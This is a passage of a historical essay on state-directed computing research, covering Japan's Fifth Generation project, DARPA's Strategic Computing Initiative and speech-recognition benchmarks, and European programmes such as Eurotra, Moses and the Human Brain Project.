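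Two other evaluators reached similar conclusions. Hervé Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project*, considered the scientific success beyond dispute but had expected some real use by then. Even the Japanese computer makers, which had supplied the researchers, did not seem to be using the technology in their products. Gallaire, who had led a European laboratory similar to ICOT, also asked for comparisons of cost and development time on ordinary tasks such as a payroll program. Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, came from outside the field and was less impressed by the applications, because researchers elsewhere had done similar things on conventional computers.

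Despite their different verdicts, the evaluators therefore agreed that ICOT had built an original system that worked but had not shown why anyone else should adopt it.

### Why the field went elsewhere

Special hardware gave ICOT a head start, but the lead did not grow. According to Kahaner, ICOT's sequential processors quadrupled in speed every three years, and so did the number of components on a chip. ICOT's machines were improving at about the same pace as the chips inside them, and makers of general-purpose processors were using the same advances. Those companies could also spread their design costs over far more customers. Other researchers found ways to translate Prolog efficiently into instructions for ordinary processors, which removed much of the reason to buy a special one.

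ICOT gave away its software in 1992, but the full system needed an ICOT machine to run on, and few people outside the project had one. Michard advised moving it to standard processors, and MITI funded a two-year follow-on project to do so. ICOT closed in 1995. A 2024 retrospective, Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project*, says the market ignored both the machines and the free software. By the time ICOT released the software, other researchers had spent a decade building their tools for ordinary computers. In Arthur's terms, the rival design had thousands of adopters and ICOT's had hardly any.

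Faster inference also turned out to be the wrong thing to improve. People had to write an expert system's rules and revise them whenever they conflicted or failed to cover a case. People also know many things they cannot put into rules, such as how to recognise a face or a spoken word. Even the Japanese agency that had organised the planning acknowledged that expert systems would not spread much further without better methods of developing them. During the 1980s and 1990s, speech and vision researchers turned increasingly to statistical methods and neural networks, which learn patterns from data.

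The project could reach its technical goals without changing its field because its planners measured progress in logical inferences per second, which mattered only if logical inference was what held AI back. As Dosi's account of paradigms would predict, the approach determined how progress was measured. Engineers at ICOT could raise the number every year without learning whether the approach was right. Regularly comparing the approach with other methods on tasks that users cared about would have given a better warning.

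The state's responsibility for the effort itself is unusually clear, because MITI paid for it, no company was building such machines on the same scale, and the work faded once the money stopped. Logic programming benefited from the project, especially in languages that combine logic with numerical constraints, and Japan gained a generation of skilled computer scientists. The project may have had its largest effect abroad, where it helped prompt new computing programmes by DARPA in the United States and by the European Community.

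In hindsight, half of the bet was sound. Today's AI systems run on thousands of processors working in parallel, but those processors mostly multiply numbers rather than follow logical rules.

The direct cost was modest for a national programme, but the value of the neglected alternatives is harder to estimate. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, at the laboratories of the broadcaster NHK, published the neocognitron, a pattern-recognition neural network whose layered structure anticipated later image-recognition systems. A programme on the scale of ICOT might have taken that work further. But 1980s computers were too slow, and digital images too scarce, for neural networks to achieve anything like what they do now, so a neural-network programme started in 1982 might also have looked like a failure in 1992.

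### The next attempt

MITI's next programme, Real World Computing, was much broader and ran for about ten years from 1992. The planners wanted computers that could deal with incomplete and uncertain information, such as speech, images and gestures, and they funded work on neural networks, statistical methods, and parallel and optical computing. Japanese companies took part alongside research institutes from Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and Singapore. In 1997 the organisers narrowed the work to parallel computing and intelligent systems for real-world information.

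Some of its most useful results were modest. Its researchers wrote SCore, software that made large groups of ordinary PCs work together as one parallel computer, nearly the opposite of ICOT's approach. They also recorded a collection of music with detailed annotations, which became a standard resource for research on analyzing music by computer.

The programme did not give Japan a lead in neural networks. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto convinced much of the field of the value of neural networks with one they trained on more than a million labelled images, using two graphics cards made for video games. MITI had put a promising approach on its list, but the data and cheap hardware that made it powerful did not exist until after the programme ended.

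### Support across the whole economy

MITI's reputation rests on far more than computers, and two sets of studies have tested its wider record. *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (Beason and Weinstein, 1993) examined whether the sectors that got the most government help grew fastest. It covered cheap loans from the state-owned Japan Development Bank, subsidies, tax relief and import protection in 13 sectors.

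Beason and Weinstein measured how much better the government treated a sector than the average sector. If a sector gets 10 per cent of its loans from the state bank and the average is 4 per cent, its advantage is 6 percentage points. A loan scheme that treats every sector alike gives none of them an advantage, so it cannot draw money and workers from one to another. They then tested whether a larger advantage led to faster productivity growth one and five years later.

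They found that a disproportionate share of support went to slow-growing sectors and to those where larger scale brought no savings. Support drew money and workers into the favoured sectors, but they found no evidence that it raised productivity. Pinkovskiy (2008), in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade*, repeated the test on 20 sectors in the 1990s, without the trade measures, and again found no reliable link between support and productivity. Support was very uneven, with the state bank's share of loans to electricity, gas and water companies 81 percentage points above the average. Tax relief seemed to raise productivity when Pinkovskiy left out mining, but the effect disappeared when he also left out machinery, where the tax data were too coarse to show which industries received it.

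These results are strong evidence against the idea that Japanese officials mainly picked future winners. They are weaker evidence that the support did harm, because well-aimed support can produce the same pattern, as in the model of Juhász and colleagues. The data also cannot show whether MITI chose well between different kinds of computer, because the sectors are so broad that "electrical machinery" covers both memory chips and washing machines.

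Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara looked more closely at the research consortia for which the VLSI project had become a model. Their first study, *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), found that companies that often took part spent more on research and got more out of it. For *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), they compiled a list of nearly every government-sponsored consortium between companies from 1980 to 1992 and had usable data on about 145. Officials at the Japanese patent office matched each consortium's goals to patent classes, and the researchers counted members' patents in those classes before, during and after the project.

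Governments tend to set up consortia in fields that are already growing, so Branstetter and Sakakibara compared members with similar companies that had not joined. Suppose members' patents in a field rise from 100 to 126 a year, while other companies' patents rise from 100 to 120. Most of the increase would have happened anyway, and the consortium can take credit only for the ratio between the two:

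126 / 120 = 1.05, or an extra 5 per cent.

The effect was about that size in their strictest test, which used US patents. Looser tests had suggested a much larger one. Consortia did better when their members already worked on similar technologies and when the research was more basic. A consortium's design seemed to matter more than its spending. The VLSI laboratory fits this pattern, since its five members all made chips and did research that preceded any particular product.

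Branstetter and Sakakibara's data have gaps. They did not know how each budget was divided, so they generally assumed equal shares for every company and year. They could not see companies' private parallel research, and their measure of how basic the research was came from a survey of only some projects. Many consortia also had to own the patents from their joint work, which gave companies a reason to hold back inventions until the project ended.

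Patents have a more serious limit as evidence about the choice of a technical path: they show how much companies invented in the chosen field, not whether it was the right field. A consortium could raise its members' patenting by 5 or 50 per cent on a kind of machine that nobody went on to use.

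## What did DARPA change in computing and AI?

Alarm in the US Congress over Japan's Fifth Generation project helped DARPA win about $1 billion for its own programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative. The programme ran from 1983 to 1993 and fell well short of its promise to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. In the same years, DARPA began testing all its speech recognition teams on the same recordings. This was a far more modest step, but it arguably changed AI research more.

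### How the agency works

The US defence secretary set up DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The armed services objected because they did not want a research body outside their control. DARPA pays universities and companies to do its research. Its programme managers choose the topics and the contractors, and can give a promising project more money or stop a weak one.

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives the fullest account of these managers at work. DARPA commissioned the book, but gave the two historians only partial access to its files and later stopped funding it. The managers usually stayed two or three years. Some were military officers who knew what the services needed, while others came from universities or industry, often with firm views on where their field should go. About twice a year, a manager gathered the leaders of related projects to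 report their progress. The researchers avoided embarrassing each other in front of the person who funded them, but the manager could learn a good deal by watching the audience.

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay and colleagues, 2018; quoted in an online review of Roland and Shiman's book, *ARPA and SCI*) recommends the DARPA model for research that serves a definite mission, in places where the existing system of innovation works badly, and on technologies at the start of an "S-curve". Such technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, and finally level off. However, a technology at the start of its curve can look much like one that will never improve.

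DARPA also needs one of the armed services or a company to take over its successful projects, so a technically sound project can still fail for lack of a customer.

### One plan for a whole field

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped design the internet's basic protocols, pictured Strategic Computing as a pyramid. At the bottom were shared services for researchers, such as networks and chip manufacturing. Above them came microelectronics, then new kinds of computer, then AI software, then military applications, with machine intelligence at the top. He expected progress to move up the pyramid, with better chips leading to faster computers that could run better AI.

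DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted the applications to drive the research. Congress and the armed services would pay for products with delivery dates, so Cooper insisted on a robot vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots and a planning system for the navy. The October 1983 plan included both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timetable. But the applications were started at the same time as the research they depended on, so their builders had to begin with whatever technology they could buy.

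For AI software, DARPA relied mainly on expert systems, the rule-based programs that were also popular when MITI planned the Fifth Generation. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second. The vehicle alone would need about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second. DARPA's planners expected faster computers to close most of that gap.

DARPA backed computers with many processors, as ICOT did in Tokyo, but it funded several competing designs. By the end of 1985 the programme had 92 projects at 60 institutions, about half of them in industry. It eventually cost just over $1 billion.

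### The vehicle, the cockpit and the fleet

The defence company Martin Marietta built the army's Autonomous Land Vehicle, which had eight wheels and was the size of a small truck. The plan called for it to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour and report what it found. At its first demonstration, in May 1985, it followed a paved road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 kilometres an hour. By November 1987 it averaged 14 kilometres an hour and could steer around plastic dustbins.

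The vehicle's vision software had much more trouble detecting the road than anyone had expected. Shadows, low sun and dirt on the tarmac all caused errors. One program worked on flat ground but failed on hills, and another handled hills but failed on curves. DARPA kept adding public demonstrations, so the engineers wrote software to pass the next one and had little time to test riskier ideas from the universities.

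The army had not asked for the vehicle and showed little interest in it. One officer complained that something so big, slow and white would make an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on the first phase.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had meanwhile converted a van into their own test vehicle, Navlab. Its successor, based on an army truck, reached 62 miles an hour on the highway with the help of a neural network. According to Roland and Shiman, Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks.

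The Pilot's Associate was supposed to combine five expert systems, which would plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft, and both companies contributed half the cost. Lockheed's version impressed observers in March 1988. DARPA then told the air force to stop experimenting and deliver a product that could go into an existing aircraft. The final demonstration, in 1992, was officially a success, but an air force scientist on the project called the result a failure, and no such system entered regular use in the 1990s.

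The navy's planning system did better. Its developers worked next to the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, using a copy of the data that the headquarters received. Officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. The navy ended up using two expert systems for planning and analysis. Planning and analysis suited written rules better than driving did, but the navy also knew what it wanted from the project.

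### Why the parts never fitted together

The plan depended on a generic expert system, a ready-made reasoning program that contractors could fill with rules for a vehicle, a cockpit or a fleet. DARPA hired two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build one. Both produced useful components but could not combine them in a program that suited every task, so the application contractors wrote their own software. Teknowledge also had trouble finding buyers. General Motors, one of its investors, wanted programs in the widely used language C, but Teknowledge could not use the money from its second DARPA contract to translate its product from LISP, the language AI specialists used.

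No manager stayed long enough to hold the plan together. Kahn and Cooper both left in 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme. DARPA lost $47.5 million when Congress cut military research at the end of 1985, and automatic spending cuts soon followed (Salisbury 2020, *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*).

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the computing office in 1987, did not believe in the plan. He compared DARPA to a swimmer struggling against the current and thought it should act like a surfer and wait for a good wave. He thought expert systems worked through clever programming for narrow tasks, and that nobody had found general principles behind them. He cut the office's budget for AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, but protected the work on parallel computers and began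 funding some research on neural networks.

By about 1990 DARPA had stopped pursuing machine intelligence as a single goal. It increasingly spent the remaining money on high-performance computing, and its aim changed from building machines that could draw logical inferences to building machines that could do a trillion arithmetic calculations a second.

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed because its parts did not connect. Apollo's engineers could plan how millions of parts would fit together because they had the parts or knew how to make them, whereas Strategic Computing's planners were trying to connect things nobody had yet invented. *ARPA and SCI* puts more of the blame on the technology. AI researchers in the 1980s had too little computing power, and their methods could not have made good use of more.

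The programme's history supports the second explanation. Computers became much faster, but expert systems did not become much more capable, because hand-written rules caused the same problems as in Japan. Better management might have saved some of the applications, but hardly the generic expert system.

### Many processors

DARPA had more success with parallel computers. The best-known was the Connection Machine, which had about 65,000 simple processors and was made by a new company called Thinking Machines. It showed that programmers could use such a machine to solve at least some problems far faster.

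But Thinking Machines depended heavily on the government. About 90 per cent of its computers went to federal agencies or defence contractors, according to *Computer technology* (Alic, 2003), another review of Roland and Shiman's book. In 1993 congressional auditors criticised DARPA for neglecting software and favouring computers from Thinking Machines and Intel. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the following year. Computers did come to use large numbers of processors, but these were ordinary mass-produced chips, and today's machines are very different from the Connection Machine.

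DARPA's most useful support may have been MOSIS, a service that let researchers choose their own chip designs. DARPA launched it before Strategic Computing and continued it under that program. MOSIS combined designs from many universities into one manufacturing run. A student could submit a design electronically and get a working chip back within about two months for a few hundred dollars. The service handled 1,880 projects in 1989. Researchers used it for experimental parallel computers, new kinds of general-purpose processor and an early graphics chip, a forerunner of the kind that later ran neural networks.

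DARPA also backed gallium arsenide chips, which can run faster than silicon chips and withstand radiation better. Alic reports that most observers saw a bureaucratic reason for this choice: the Pentagon had already assigned almost all its silicon chip research to another programme. DARPA handed the gallium arsenide work to Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme in the mid-1980s. Silicon kept improving, and gallium arsenide still serves only a small part of the market.

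### The same test for every team

DARPA stopped funding speech recognition in 1976 because it saw too little progress. It returned to the field in the mid-1980s, and one of its managers, Charles Wayne, required the funded projects to use a common evaluation. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces this idea to Wayne and to Fred Jelinek, who led speech research at IBM. The idea was partly a response to an old complaint by John Pierce of Bell Labs that impressive theories had distracted the field from how well its systems worked.

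An evaluation went roughly as follows:

1. DARPA chose a task, such as transcribing spoken questions about navy ships with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.
2. It paid for recordings of many speakers and for a correct transcript of each recording.
3. Every team received most of the recordings to build its system with, while the organisers held back the rest.
4. On a fixed date, the teams ran their systems on recordings they had never heard, and the National Bureau of Standards scored all the results in the same way.
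5. The teams then met to compare scores and explain their methods.

The score was the word error rate:

error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

If a system transcribes a 100-word passage with six words wrong, two missing and two added, its error rate is 10 per cent.

Researchers had long split their data into one part for building a system and another for testing it. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the new practice was for a whole field to reuse the same datasets as benchmarks. It gives the example of TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech that came out of DARPA's programme. Teams could now change one part of a system, score it that afternoon without waiting for the official test, and keep the change if the errors fell. The language researcher Kenneth Church called this "hill climbing" and considered it a key benefit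 of DARPA's evaluations, according to *More than Marketing?* (2024).

DARPA did not tell anyone to use statistics, but this way of working suited statistical methods very well. A statistical speech recogniser looks for the words W that best explain the audio A, which means finding the largest value of

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that audio. Researchers estimated it with hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of sounds that each produce a range of possible signals. The second term is the probability that anyone would say those words, which they estimated by counting short word sequences in a large body of text.

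Suppose the system has transcribed "turn" and the next word could be "right" or "write", which sound the same. If "turn right" occurs 300 times in the text and "turn write" three times, the system rates "right" as 100 times as likely. With more recordings and more text, the estimates improve without anyone writing a new rule. A team that relied on linguists' rules had to find and fix each mistake by hand, and its fixes often interfered with one another.

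Speech recognition improved quickly during DARPA's Strategic Computing programme. Carnegie Mellon's system recognised 250 words of continuous speech in January 1986. By 1987 it could handle 1,000 words with 95 per cent accuracy, although it took ten times as long as the speaker did. By the end of the programme, systems could recognise 10,000 words from any speaker, the target set in 1983.

Such figures depend heavily on the task. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx system got about 96 per cent of the words right when a grammar limited which words could follow each other, and about 71 per cent without one. Ordinary telephone conversations were harder still. IBM's error rate on them was about 43 per cent in 1995, about 15 per cent in 2004 after years of DARPA evaluations, and 5.5 per cent in 2017, by which time speech recognisers used neural networks.

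Statistical methods had mixed results at first. When DARPA tested translation systems in the early 1990s, IBM's statistical program wrote more fluent English than Systran, a commercial rule-based system, but conveyed less of the original meaning. Both kinds of system could compete because the test did not prescribe a method. Groups in Berkeley and Cambridge even entered speech recognisers that relied partly on neural networks, and these did respectably.

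*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that DARPA had the authority and money to make common evaluation the norm, and that this encouraged AI's shift from symbolic methods to machine learning. It is harder to say how much of that shift DARPA caused, because IBM researchers had used statistical methods for speech since the 1970s, helped develop common evaluation and supplied some of the data. Statistical speech recognition would probably have spread without DARPA, but more slowly, because companies had little reason to share data with competitors or publish their error rates.

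Common evaluation also has a drawback. Bernard Koch and David Peterson argue that benchmarks have made AI research too uniform, because researchers who must beat the best score to publish will improve a proven method rather than risk a new one. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports their observation that several machine-learning alternatives to neural networks faded quickly after about 2014, partly because benchmarks suited neural networks, which improve reliably with more data and computation. DARPA's speech tests measured only word errors, so teams gained nothing by building systems whose workings people could understand. DARPA set up programmes for explainable AI only much later.

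### Who paid for neural networks?

Several public agencies supported neural networks before they were useful, mostly with small sums. The US Navy's research office paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. Interest fell after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised perceptrons in a 1969 book. The navy office and a private foundation later supported the research behind a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, which popularised the method still used to train neural networks.

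DARPA studied neural networks from October 1987 to February 1988. The study led to proposals for a programme costing hundreds of millions of dollars, but DARPA began with one costing tens of millions, which was sensible for a promising method with few proven uses. The money did not make neural networks the leading approach, and in the 1990s many researchers turned to other statistical methods that were easier to analyse and needed less computation.

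Companies also kept neural network research going. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun and colleagues built networks that read handwritten digits, and banks used them to process cheques.

Canada's best-known contribution came through CIFAR, a research institute funded by governments and private donors. CIFAR helped bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987, and in 2004 it started a programme on neural computation that he led. The programme cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year. By 2012 it had cost a few million in total, less than 1 per cent of what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing. The programme regularly brought scattered researchers together and paid some of them to work on ideas that most of their colleagues considered unpromising.

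DARPA's speech tests then helped the outsiders in a way nobody had planned. In 2009 Hinton's students showed on the TIMIT recordings that deep neural networks, which have many layers, could compete with the established methods. DARPA opened a programme on deep learning the same year. In 2012 Hinton's group won over much of the field with its image-recognition network. This surprised most researchers, who had regarded deep networks as impractical to run and inelegant in theory, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025).

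CIFAR kept a group of neural network researchers working until cheap graphics chips and large collections of images made their approach powerful. It did not choose neural networks for the whole field, and did not have the money to do so. A funder can afford to support many unfashionable ideas in this way without knowing which will succeed. Choosing a path for the field, as DARPA did with expert systems, costs far more and requires officials to be right about both the technology and the timing. Several agencies, universities and companies supported neural networks in different decades, so no single funder was indispensable. CIFAR's judgement is also easy to admire now because few people remember the small programmes that supported ideas that did not succeed.

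### How much credit does DARPA deserve?

People remember DARPA for the ARPANET, the computer network that led to the internet, and for its early support of interactive computing. Sceptics point out that its failures get much less attention. DARPA published no annual report on Strategic Computing after 1988, and its directors left the programme out when they listed the agency's successes for Congress. Roland and Shiman asked veterans of the programme to name one document about it that could be taken at face value, and the veterans couldn't.

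Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85 per cent of DARPA's projects fail. The agency could still be a good investment. If 85 per cent of the money produces nothing, the whole portfolio breaks even when the other 15 per cent returns about 6.7 times its cost. But anyone who studies only the famous successes will overestimate both the managers' judgement and the chance that the next programme will work.

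Supporters of Strategic Computing can point to one striking success, a planning program called DART that grew out of it and helped the US military organise transport for the Gulf War of 1991. Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, said that within months DART had repaid 30 years of the agency's spending on AI. Reis was not a neutral judge, and his claim may reflect how inefficient military transport planning had been. Even so, DART was a useful product of rule-based AI.

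Salisbury accepts that the programme had such successes but considers them small next to its cost and its promises. Alic thinks it misleading to call the whole programme a failure, because its goals kept changing and complex technologies take decades to mature. The programme did fail to achieve its stated aim of machine intelligence, but DARPA deserves some credit for cutting its support for expert systems once they had disappointed, which it did more quickly than the Department of Energy cut its support for Solyndra.

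The value of what DARPA neglected is harder to judge. Neural networks were the obvious alternative to expert systems, but a shortage of computing power limited them, as it did in Japan. Alic also points out that Roland and Shiman do not say how much DARPA and other agencies spent on similar research before and after the programme. Without those figures, nobody can tell how much of the $1 billion paid for research that would not have happened otherwise.

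## What did Europe's research programmes achieve when they chose a path?

A DARPA manager could move money between projects within months. European research officials have less freedom, because governments settle research budgets years ahead and teams from several countries share each project. Officials have still chosen some very specific technologies. In the 1980s they backed hand-written grammar rules for translating between Europe's languages, and in 2013 they backed a plan to simulate the human brain in a computer.

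### How a framework programme chooses

The current framework programme, Horizon Europe, runs from 2021 to 2027 and has a budget of about €95 billion. Deciding who gets the money takes several steps:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a total budget and broad areas of research.
2. The member states' governments and the European Parliament amend and adopt the proposal.
3. Commission officials consult national representatives, write detailed work programmes and publish calls for proposals.
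4. Consortia of universities and companies, usually from at least three countries, apply, and outside experts score the applications.
5. The winners sign contracts that often last three or four years.

In the 1980s the European Parliament only gave an opinion, as Veronesi (1983) did on its behalf for ESPRIT, the first large European computing programme. Under the usual "shared cost" terms of the time, the European Community, the EU's predecessor, paid half of a project's costs and the participants paid the rest, although universities could instead claim all the extra costs of taking part (Arnold and Sadler, *Eurotra*, 1992).

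Programmes like this are slow to start and to stop. Officials can drop a topic from the next call for proposals, but if they end a project early they have to answer to partners in several countries who have hired staff and committed their own money. Experts checked each programme every year and carried out a more strategic assessment every five years, according to *ESPRIT programme monitoring, assessment and evaluation*, a page on CORDIS, the EU's research information service. A five-year assessment can easily arrive after governments have begun negotiating the next budget.

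One advantage of steering technology through calls for proposals is that officials can describe the result they want and let teams with rival methods compete for the money. But they can also write a call so narrowly that only one method fits.

### Two answers to Japan

Like DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, ESPRIT was partly a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The Commission planned it with twelve of Europe's largest electronics companies. Its first phase began in 1984 and cost about 1.5 billion ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro), half of it from the Community. CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988* lists its aims as supplying the basic technologies that European companies would need in the 1990s, encouraging cooperation between those companies and preparing international standards. Standards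 later helped European mobile phones, through GSM, far more than they helped European high-definition television.

ESPRIT covered chips, software, information processing, office systems and factory automation. Its planners bet mainly on cooperation. They funded many approaches at once and revised the list in consultation with industry, whereas Japan's planners had built their project around logical inference.

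The first official verdict on ESPRIT was very favourable. The Council of the European Communities (1988) cited a review board's findings that the programme was progressing faster than expected and had started cooperation across Europe. But the board had reported within about two years of the launch, when it could judge the cooperation much better than the technology. CORDIS's *Commission reply to criticism of ESPRIT, RACE and DRIVE* records that a later board recommended replacing ESPRIT, along with programmes on telecommunications and road transport, with new research. The board did not dispute that some of the projects had value. ESPRIT continued in revised form until 1998.

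Britain started the Alvey programme in 1983 in response to Japan. It cost about £350 million over five years, of which the government paid £200 million and industry the rest. Alvey supported chips, software engineering, better ways for people to use computers, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which included expert systems. Researchers at Sussex and Manchester universities, who carried out the official evaluation, found good technical results and closer ties between companies and universities, but little improvement in the British computer industry's market position.

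Brian Oakley, who had directed Alvey, reached a similar view of ESPRIT in *To Do the Right Thing for the Wrong Reason* (Oakley, 1995). He accepted that supporters had oversold it as the saviour of Europe's computer industry, which had at best stabilised. He thought its real success was that European specialists now routinely worked together. That was a real benefit, but it had little to do with the direction of computing, and neither programme left Europe on a different technical path from the United States.

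### Eurotra's rules

Officials had a clearer choice of technology in machine translation. In the mid-1970s the Commission bought Systran, an American rule-based program. European researchers thought they could do better, and that Europeans should build the tool for European languages. In 1975 the Commission brought together representatives of about thirty universities and research centres, and their work led to Eurotra.

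Eurotra also relied on hand-written rules, but with a more systematic design. It was to translate each sentence in three steps:

1. Analysis turns the sentence into a tree that shows its structure. For "John kissed Mary", the verb is at the top, with John as the one who acts and Mary as the one acted upon, and a label records the past tense.
2. Transfer replaces the words with those of the other language and changes the tree as little as possible.
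3. Synthesis puts the new words in the right order and gives them the right endings.

The design made sense because the Community had so many languages. Translating among n languages involves n × (n − 1) directions, so when the Community grew from seven official languages to nine, the total rose from 42 to 72. Each language needed only one set of rules for analysis and one for synthesis, or 18 sets for nine languages. But linguists had to write transfer rules for all 72 directions, so they wanted to keep the transfer step small.

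Linguists could also read the rules. Arnold and Sadler, who worked on the programme, valued how each transfer rule turned part of one tree directly into part of another, which made the process easier to follow than in older systems. But the complete system was so complex and slow that testing it was frustrating. People who can read every rule may still struggle to predict how thousands of them will work together.

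The Council approved Eurotra in November 1982, but the Commission then had to negotiate a contract with each country, so the main work could not start until autumn 1985. Lawson (1981) had reported in The Times that the Commission was seeking £6 million, but the phase from 1985 to 1990 alone cost about 44 million ECU, roughly half of it from national governments. A final phase ran until 1992. At its peak, Eurotra had more than 200 researchers (Maegaard, 1995, *EUROTRA, History and Results*).

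### What Eurotra produced

The Council had asked for an "operational system prototype" that industry could develop further. Oakley says nobody ever built one. Arnold and Sadler point to several working prototypes, which covered an unusual number of languages and were usually right when they produced a translation at all. But they concede that nearly all fell far short of commercial systems in vocabulary and speed. The Language Industry Monitor (1991) reported that the Commission eventually gave up on high-quality, fully automatic translation and accepted that Eurotra was research rather than prototype development.

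Oakley argued that the choice of participants had determined the outcome. Governments named the institutes, mostly ones they already helped to fund, and the academic linguists there were more interested in grammar than in dictionaries or users. They hardly tested how well the system translated. Oakley thought an experienced software company would have engineered a better product, but one that translated no better than Systran.

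He also thought the Community had missed a more modest and more useful tool, a computer workbench for human translators. If it had nearly doubled their output, the Commission might have saved

500 posts × 100,000 ECU = 50 million ECU a year,

which is more than Eurotra's whole budget for 1985 to 1990. This was a rough guess based on well-run translation services in North America, but it shows how expensive a neglected alternative can be. Meanwhile Commission staff were making more use of the program that Eurotra's researchers had hoped to surpass. Senez (1994) put Systran's output at only 4,000 pages in 1988, and by 1994 it had reached 140,000.

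Eurotra's technology found one clear commercial use. A Danish company, Lingtech, used a system built from it to translate chemical patents from English into Danish. Maegaard, whose centre maintained the system's general dictionary, reports that it saved the company 60 to 75 per cent of its translation costs. Patents suited written rules because their vocabulary is narrow and predictable. Eurotra also trained most of the first computational linguists in several countries. It was fairly successful as a research and training programme, although the Council had funded it to produce a translation system.

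### Moses and the statistical approach

Statistical translation programs learn from text that people have already translated. The program matches up phrases in the two languages and counts how often each pair occurs together:

probability of a translation = times the two phrases match / times the original phrase appears

If "come into force" appears 1,000 times in English laws and matches "entrer en vigueur" in 800 of the French versions, the program gives that translation a probability of 0.8. As in speech recognition, it uses a second set of counts to favour word sequences that people write. The EU had produced the kind of text these programs need because it had to publish its laws in every official language.

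Hieu Hoang began writing Moses, a free program of this type, at the University of Edinburgh in 2005, under the supervision of Philipp Koehn. A summer workshop in the United States improved it in 2006. EU funding through the EuroMatrix project came after this promising start, according to *Moses MT Market report* (Ruopp and van der Meer, 2015). EuroMatrix's researchers had applied through a call for proposals. They planned to build translation systems for all pairs of EU languages, combine statistics with linguistic rules and hold an international evaluation every year, according to CORDIS's *Teaching computers to translate*. A successor, EuroMatrixPlus, had a budget of €5.94 million for 2009 to 2012, and another project, MosesCore, later supported the software.

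| | Eurotra | Moses |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Rules written by linguists | Statistics from translated text |
| European support began | 1982 | 2006 |
| Who selected the teams | Mainly national governments | The Commission, through a call for proposals |
| Starting point | A design on paper | Working software |
| Tests against other systems | Almost none | Every year |
| Commercial use | A patent translation system and a few smaller projects | About a fifth of the market in 2014 |

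The market share is an estimate by Ruopp and van der Meer, who counted 21 Moses-based suppliers out of 64, with combined revenue of about $45 million. Their organisation was a partner in MosesCore, and they included products that mixed Moses with other technology. Google, Microsoft and the other large online services built their own software, but Moses let small companies offer translation without developing a program themselves. By 2013 it was also the core of the Commission's in-house service, which had replaced Systran. *Moses at the European Commission* (Tyers, 2013) describes a team of about five working on 24 languages, with around 10 million pieces of translated text for most language pairs. The service beat Google on EU documents but not on general text.

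The EU deserves only part of the credit for this. *EuroMatrix* (Koehn, 2007) lists DARPA and the US National Science Foundation among the other supporters of Moses, and the field was already moving towards statistical methods. European money made the software more reliable, kept it free and extended the work to languages that large companies had less reason to cover.

The comparison is also unfair to Eurotra's planners in one respect, because they could hardly have chosen statistical translation in 1982, when computers were too slow and there was too little digital text. But they could have tested their system regularly and changed course when IBM's researchers revived the statistical approach at the end of the decade. In 1991, Arnold and Sadler still believed that any future system should include rules. One of five new projects looked at adding probabilities to Eurotra's design, but only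 in the final phase, when the Commission opened part of the budget to outside proposals. Oakley suspected that a larger investment in language resources would only have given more people a stake in the traditional approach.

Statistical translation did not last either. Neural networks replaced it from about 2016, so Moses was a good choice for roughly a decade. The yearly evaluation outlasted the software. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind today's LLMs, and used the evaluation's 2014 test data to show how well it translated.

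### The promise to simulate a brain

In 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, gave a talk about building a realistic computer model of the human brain. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* describes the talk as very persuasive. In 2013 the Commission chose the Human Brain Project, which Markram led, as one of its first two "flagships", very large projects meant to last ten years. The other studied graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick.

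Markram said that the project could simulate the human brain at the level of its cells within a decade. Many neuroscientists considered this far-fetched. They did not know enough about how brain cells are connected, or which details mattered, to say what such a model should contain. The consortium's funding application was more cautious. It proposed a shared computing infrastructure for brain research that would "ultimately" help to reproduce the brain's computational abilities. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that it would have won the money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal", according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

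The Human Brain Project was to receive €1 billion but got €607 million. Scientific American puts the EU's share at €406 million. The official final assessment, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), counts the whole €607 million as EU funding, but the lower figure is more plausible because the EU's flagship projects also relied on money from their partners.

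### The revolt and the reorganisation

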